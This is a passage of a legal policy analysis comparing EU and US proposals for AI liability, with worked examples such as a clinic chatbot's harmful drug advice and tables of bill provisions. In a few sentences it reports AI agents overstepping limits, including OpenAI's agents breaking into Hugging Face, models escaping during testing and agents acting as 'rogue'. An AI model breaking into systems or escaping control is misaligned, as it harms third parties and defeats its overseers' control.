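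In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would add more such safety rules, including required child-safety testing for AI companions. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), adoption is unlikely before 2028. If the Act passes, a company that skipped a required test might face a presumption that its chatbot was defective.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

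In 2022 the Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness or other fault. It would have applied to any kind of loss that national law compensates, including discrimination, and both individuals and companies could have used it.

Under the proposal, if a company refused to provide evidence about a high-risk system, someone with a plausible claim could have asked a court to order its disclosure before suing. A rejected job applicant might have used this to find out who was responsible for a screening tool. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

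The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. Suppose the applicant proved that an employer had carelessly given the tool bad data, and that she was rejected because of the tool's score. If the bad data was reasonably likely to have affected the score, the court could have presumed that it did, without requiring her to trace the error through the model. The employer could have rebutted the presumption, and the proposal made exceptions for cases in which she could reasonably get the evidence herself.

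The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The European Parliament's main centrist groups argued about that decision in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

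Van Sparrentak's comparison is a better argument for the Product Liability Directive, which already makes software companies liable for injuries much as it does charger makers. Kokalari's answer has a bigger weakness, because the AI Act does not compensate anyone and some of its most relevant duties will not apply for at least a year. The withdrawn law would have been most useful to people whom the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as rejected applicants. Even for them, it would only have made existing claims easier to prove, so it would not have helped where national law does not compensate purely financial losses.

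Van Sparrentak also wants a new liability act to cover the development and testing of AI. This would fill a gap in the Product Liability Directive, under which a company is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A model that escapes from a test may therefore fall outside the law even if it injures someone. Stanciuc notes that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

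### A clinic's chatbot gives dangerous advice

Suppose a private clinic in Germany launches a chatbot in January 2027. Its own staff wrote the software, which sends patients' questions and medication lists to an American developer's model through an API. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot says yes. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and five days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. Her losses come to €30,000, including lost wages and compensation for pain.

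| Defendant | What she has to prove | Likely defences |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic, as the chatbot's manufacturer | The chatbot was defective and caused the bleeding. | The answer was information, not a product; she was partly at fault. |
| The clinic, as her healthcare provider under German law | The clinic was careless and this caused the bleeding. | It tested and supervised the chatbot properly. |
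| The developer, as the maker of a component | The model was defective, made the chatbot defective and so caused the bleeding. | The fault lay in the clinic's design or instructions; nobody could have discovered the defect. |
| The developer's importer or authorised representative in the EU | The same as against the developer, and that the company has this role. | The same as the developer's; it does not have this role. |

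She would start with the conversation, her hospital records and the leaflet from the ibuprofen packet, which warns people on blood thinners. This evidence should make her claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. The clinic would have to produce its instructions to the model and the medication list it sent. The developer would have to produce any relevant tests on drug interactions. If either refused, the court would presume its product was defective.

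If the records show that the clinic's software sent another patient's medication list, which did not include warfarin, then the model gave a sensible answer to the wrong facts, and the clinic alone would probably be liable. If the list was correct and the developer's tests had shown that the model often missed this interaction, both companies would probably be liable.

The records might also leave the cause unclear. This matters less for her claim against the clinic, because the clinic is responsible for the whole chatbot, including the model. She only has to show that the chatbot was not as safe as people could expect. To win against the developer, she has to show that the model was at least likely to be defective. If the clinic is insolvent, whether she gets paid could depend on showing this.

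A ban on medical use in the developer's terms cannot limit the developer's liability to the patient. But unless the developer knew that many clinics ignored the ban, it could plausibly argue that the ban meant nobody was entitled to expect safe medical advice from the model.

The AI Act would not help her much in 2027. If the chatbot counted as a medical device that needed outside certification, it would be a high-risk system, but the duties for high-risk systems of that kind start in August 2028. The EU's medical device rules already apply. If they required a certificate and the clinic never obtained one, she could argue that the chatbot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement and that the court should presume it was defective.

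If the court holds both companies liable, the patient can collect the full €30,000 from the developer, which could then try to recover it from the clinic under the indemnity in their contract. The clinic would have to rely on national contract law to resist, because the directive protects only the patient from the terms of that contract.

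## United States bills and model laws that would reallocate liability

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive. Each state has its own law on defective products, so someone injured by a chatbot may win or lose depending on whether her state's courts treat software as a product. Congress could set one rule for the whole country, or states could change their own. The main proposals are:

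- The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.
- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released in March 2026.
- Two model bills for states from July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). They have no legal force unless a state legislature adopts them.
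- The CLAIM Act, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in October 2026.

The table compares the AI LEAD Act with the two model bills.

| Point | AI LEAD Act | Model product liability bill | Model catastrophe bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Mainly the developer | Developers, distributors and deployers | Frontier developers only |
| Basis of liability | Carelessness, a broken promise about the product, or strict liability for a defect | The state's product liability law | Strict liability, without proof of a defect |
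| Joint liability | Unclear | Yes, for companies whose conduct helped to cause the harm | Yes, among the developers that contributed to the model |
| If the developer is absent or insolvent | The deployer takes its place | The victim can claim from any other liable company | The victim can claim from any other liable developer |
| Contract terms | Voids waivers and unreasonable limits on liability | Voids indemnities that protect the developer | Voids indemnities that protect the developer |
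| Harm | Injury, property damage, distress, and financial or reputational loss | Whatever the state's product liability law covers | At least 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Effect on state law | Overrides it only where the two conflict | Adds to it | Adds to it |

The liability rules in Blackburn's draft closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), both cover the same kinds of claim and much the same harms, and treat deployers similarly. Two years after enactment, the draft would also repeal Section 230, which protects websites from liability for other people's content.

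### Whom the victim could sue

The AI LEAD Act would direct claims over AI to the developer instead of the deployer, who now faces most of them. A deployer that uses a system as the developer intended would not be liable under the Act just for using it, and a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was in court and able to pay. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it intentionally misused the system or substantially modified it in a way the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

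This would help the neighbour injured by the hardware shop's chatbot. She could sue the developer even though she has no contract with it, and she would not have to argue over whether a model is a product. If the shop were bankrupt, she would still have a defendant that could pay, provided the model was at fault.

But the Act could also excuse a deployer that could have prevented the harm cheaply. The company that sells the medicine app would not reduce its liability under the Act by hiring a pharmacist to check answers. The developer could require those checks in its contract, and an injured patient could still try to sue the deployer for negligence under state law. The deployer would probably argue that such a claim conflicts with its right to dismissal, and the bill does not clearly settle whether it does.

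The bill's definitions suit finished products better than models accessed through an API. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system, and the definition of an AI system covers most software that makes recommendations. A bank that builds a chatbot around another company's model has arguably produced an AI system. If courts agreed, the bank's customers could sue the bank as the chatbot's developer. The protection for deployers would then mainly help businesses that buy ready-made products.

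The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill classes the frontier model itself as a product, even if the developer delivers it as a service or through a software interface, and makes the developer its manufacturer. A developer could escape that role by proving that somebody else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. Writing instructions for the model, connecting it to documents or routinely fine-tuning it would not count as such an alteration. A developer therefore could not avoid responsibility for a faulty model just because a bank had turned it into a mortgage chatbot.

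Deployers would also be liable under this bill if the model was defective and their own conduct helped cause the harm. The institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), is misleading on this point. It states that liability falls only on frontier developers and not on start-ups, but later lists deployers among the companies that can be jointly liable.

The catastrophe bill exempts deployers, unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer. The exemption covers only claims under that bill, so a careless deployer could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

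### Carelessness, defects and catastrophes

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or supplying a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Only the last is strict liability, meaning the developer would have to pay even if it had taken all possible care. The victim would still have to prove the defect.

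The bill would make some of that proof easier. A court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of other causes. The bill also defines a product's design to include unexpected behaviour, so a developer could not defend itself just by saying that nobody had designed its agent to break into a plumber's calendar.

A claimant who alleges careless design would have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not expressly define that term, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Courts might take years to agree on what it means.

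Another objection is that the Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* warns that this could raise concerns about fairness and due process. Past victims would benefit, but a company cannot take precautions against an accident that has already happened. Congress could remove this provision without weakening the incentive to prevent future harm.

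Trahan's draft is stricter. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as an attempt to clarify developers' liability for their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. The draft could therefore help the homeowner whose water heater burst, even if the developer had tested its model carefully.

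Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as warning that an AI agent might do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three legal changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

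A developer might reasonably object to paying for accidents it could not have prevented at a sensible cost. Supporters can answer that somebody has to bear those losses, and that a developer can spread them across its customers through its prices. This answer is weaker when the deployer caused the problem, for instance by giving an agent access to years of old email. Making the developer pay for that would give the deployer less reason to be careful.

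The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, like blasting. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims cannot prove defects or carelessness when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. The bill applies to development and training as well as release, so it also covers harm from a model that escapes during testing.

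The bill would do nothing for most victims because its thresholds are so high. A family's claim could also depend on unrelated deaths, because the bill adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over any 12 months. If 99 people died in separate incidents, none of their families could use the bill, but one more death within the period would give all 100 families a claim. The first family might wait most of a year to find out whether it had a claim.

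A developer may not have enough money to compensate victims of the largest disasters. If a developer worth $20 billion caused $100 billion of harm, victims could recover at most 20 cents on the dollar from it. The bill makes other developers that contributed to the model jointly liable, but there may be none, and the bill does not require insurance. Strict liability could still give the developer a strong reason to prevent a disaster.

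### When one company cannot pay

If the developer is insolvent or a court has no power over it, the AI LEAD Act would let the victim recover from the deployer whatever the developer would have owed. Before offering their systems in the United States, foreign developers would also have to appoint someone there to receive legal papers. These rules could prevent a repeat of the Texas case in which the Chinese seller of a remote control never responded to a lawsuit after a toddler swallowed the remote's battery.

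When a developer supplies its model through an API, however, the deployer is often the company that cannot pay. The Act makes the developer liable for its own faulty model, but its rule for cases where both companies are at fault is confusing. It provides that each may be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but a company that is jointly and severally liable normally owes the whole sum.

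If each company owed only its portion, the patient in the medicine app example would recover $300,000 less from the developer and the poorer deployer. The sponsors' summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* describes the companies as jointly and severally liable and does not mention portions. Unless Congress corrects the text, a developer could argue that it owes only its portion.

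The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill is clearer, though still ambiguous. It makes each company jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and a developer might also read that phrase as limiting its liability to its own share. But the bill lets a company that has paid recover contributions from the others, which suggests that a company may have to pay more than its share.

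LawAI recommended joint liability to the Senate in November 2023. Writing for LawAI in *AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) argued that victims know little about who in the chain caused their injuries. If a victim could recover everything from one company, better-resourced companies could then bargain over their shares.

This can be harsh on a developer that was only 10 per cent at fault and must also pay a bankrupt deployer's 90 per cent share. Otherwise the victim bears that loss, and she usually had no say in which businesses got access to the model. The developer could have checked whether its customer was insured.

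### Caps and indemnities

A rule that makes the developer liable may achieve little if the developer can recover the money from its customer. The proposals differ most in how they deal with this.

The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm that their products cause. A court might use this to strike down the standard liability cap of 12 months' fees. But the Act does not expressly ban indemnities that require the deployer to reimburse the developer, since these do not limit what the developer owes the victim. The Act does let a deployer that has paid in an absent developer's place recover the money, so the deployer could argue that the contract cannot take away this right. That argument would not clearly help a deployer if the developer had been sued directly and sought reimbursement.

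Both Future of Life Institute bills close this loophole by voiding clauses that require others to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bills. If a developer was 60 per cent to blame for the injuries of the hardware shop's neighbour, the product liability bill would let it recover only the shop's 40 per cent share, whatever the contract said.

Arnold made a similar recommendation in 2023. Developers of highly desirable models have the bargaining power to demand contract clauses pushing liability onto small businesses that can neither prevent the harm nor pay for it. Arnold would limit such clauses but still let developers voluntarily protect their users, for example by promising to cover copyright claims against them.

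Some indemnities are easier to defend. *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, in Bloomberg Government, advises developers to make clients cover lawsuits that arise from the clients' own modifications or high-risk uses. If a clinic secretly uses a model for a purpose the developer has banned, it seems fair for the clinic to pay. Under the product liability bill, the developer could still recover the clinic's share through contribution, which in an extreme case could be most of the award. But without the indemnity, the developer would lose the certainty of a promise made in advance and often couldn't recover its legal costs.

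The institute's ban covers only liability under the two bills, so an indemnity might survive if a victim won an ordinary negligence claim instead. The bills also void clauses that would send victims' claims to arbitration, but the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that forbid arbitration of a particular kind of claim, and only Congress could make an exception.

### Financial losses and missing records

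The AI LEAD Act would help people who have lost only money more than the other texts here. If the customer whose bank charged her for early repayment lived in the United States, she could sue the developer, provided that a defect in the model or the developer's carelessness had caused her loss. The Act would also cover damage to reputation and serious distress, so a child harmed by sexualised conversations with a chatbot would not need to show a physical injury.

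The main objection is that this would expose developers to the almost unlimited claims that the economic loss rule is meant to prevent. Claimants would have to prove a defect or carelessness, which would rule out some of those claims, but the Act sets no overall limit. Only individuals and attorneys general could sue under the Act, so a company such as Hugging Face could not.

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would leave each state's restrictions on claims for financial loss in place, but it would require developers to keep logs of model behaviour, test results and incident reports for at least six years after releasing a model. If a developer failed to produce relevant records, the court could assume that those records would have counted against the developer.

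The bill's record-keeping requirement would help a victim whose case depends on what the developer knew, but it applies only to developers. A bank could still lose the instructions and documents it gave its chatbot, which may be the best evidence of the bank's own mistake. Keeping detailed logs for six years would also create privacy risks, though the bill does not expressly require developers to store every conversation.

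### Immunity for developers

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. According to PYMNTS (2025), it would shield developers from some civil claims if they publicly disclosed their models' design specifications, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for how they used AI. The bill, as published on congress.wiki, would override state claims over errors that arise when a professional uses AI to serve clients, with exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use.

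Giving developers immunity is more reasonable when a doctor uses the tool than when a consumer relies on a chatbot alone, because doctors are trained to question a recommendation and most have insurance. Published specifications would also help doctors choose a suitable tool. But the bill could leave some injured patients with nobody to sue. If a model has a rare fault that even a careful doctor could not have spotted, the doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune.

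*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

Inspectors might find a danger before anyone gets hurt, while courts usually act afterwards. But certification bodies competing for developers' business might be too lenient with them. The protection covers only misuse, so it should not affect someone who asked an honest question and got a false answer.

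Arnold argues that somebody else's misuse of a model should not excuse its developer from liability. People who knowingly commit crimes are hard to deter with lawsuits, and many have too little money to compensate their victims. Arnold would make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

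Arnold acknowledges that if developers were liable for harm after a model is stolen but not after they publish its parameters, they might publish them to avoid liability. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill removes much of that incentive by holding developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the five years after an open release. This liability could discourage developers from releasing open models, which many small businesses and researchers rely on.

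The proposals also disagree about how much weight courts should give a good safety record. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court could consider whether a product complied with safety laws, but compliance would not settle the case. The institute's product liability bill would treat compliance with regulations and voluntary standards similarly. Certification would therefore help a developer defend itself, but a victim could still show that the inspectors had missed something.

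### The Trump administration and existing law

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the administration was sceptical of any approach imposing strict requirements on companies.

By autumn, senior officials were promoting liability as an alternative to regulation. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" that month, but on 29 September he signed an accord on frontier model safety with leading AI executives. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the White House's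 measures as voluntary and reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

After Anthropic disclosed further incidents in October, the administration became more forceful. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers on 9 October to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland reports that the task force did not specify the consequences for companies that did not. Trump also said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

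The administration had therefore moved from seeking to limit some developer liability to relying on liability to keep AI safe, while still opposing new safety rules. The two positions on liability may be consistent, because a developer could be liable for its own faulty model but not for a criminal's use of a sound one. In his statement, Bessent did not address that distinction or say whether a careful developer should have to pay.

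Under existing law, victims can sue now, and courts can adapt old principles to new facts without Congress having to predict how AI will develop. But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law had not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Settlements can leave such questions unanswered for years.

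Hawley wants Congress to act sooner, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call. He sponsors both the AI LEAD Act and the narrower Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents. The CLAIM Act comes from a Democrat, so Republican support for it may be harder to win.

### Federal override of state law

Congress could also prevent states from adopting stronger rules. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Rozen (2026) reports that the draft would bar states from passing laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but let them regulate how people use AI.

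That distinction would be hard to apply to liability. An ordinary negligence claim does not target AI, so it should survive. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill is much more vulnerable, because it declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer could argue that the institute's product liability bill also targets AI, while a state would reply that the bill only applies familiar rules to a new product. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, could cause the same dispute, since it covers both developers and users.

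The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of Democrats, said on the day the draft was released that it could not support it. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would require model cards, independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers, with duties that depend on their size (Capitol Releases). It would also set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. A reporting standard need not prevent an injured person from claiming damages, but a developer might argue that a state court was using a damages award to impose its own safety duties.

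Congress can reduce this uncertainty with a savings clause, which states that a federal law leaves certain state laws in force. Arnold recommended one in 2023. A draft statute by Ball, who favours national rules for developers, would also preserve states' authority over how people use AI, along with general laws such as contract, consumer protection and common law.

The wording of such a clause affects which state laws survive. Blackburn's draft would preserve "generally applicable law", including common law, according to Barnes & Thornburg, though some of its other provisions would override conflicting state rules. A clause like that protects negligence claims better than it protects state statutes written specifically for AI. If a state adopted the Future of Life Institute's bills because its existing law was too weak, a federal law could displace those new rules first. The AI LEAD Act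 avoids much of this problem by expressly allowing states to provide stronger protection.
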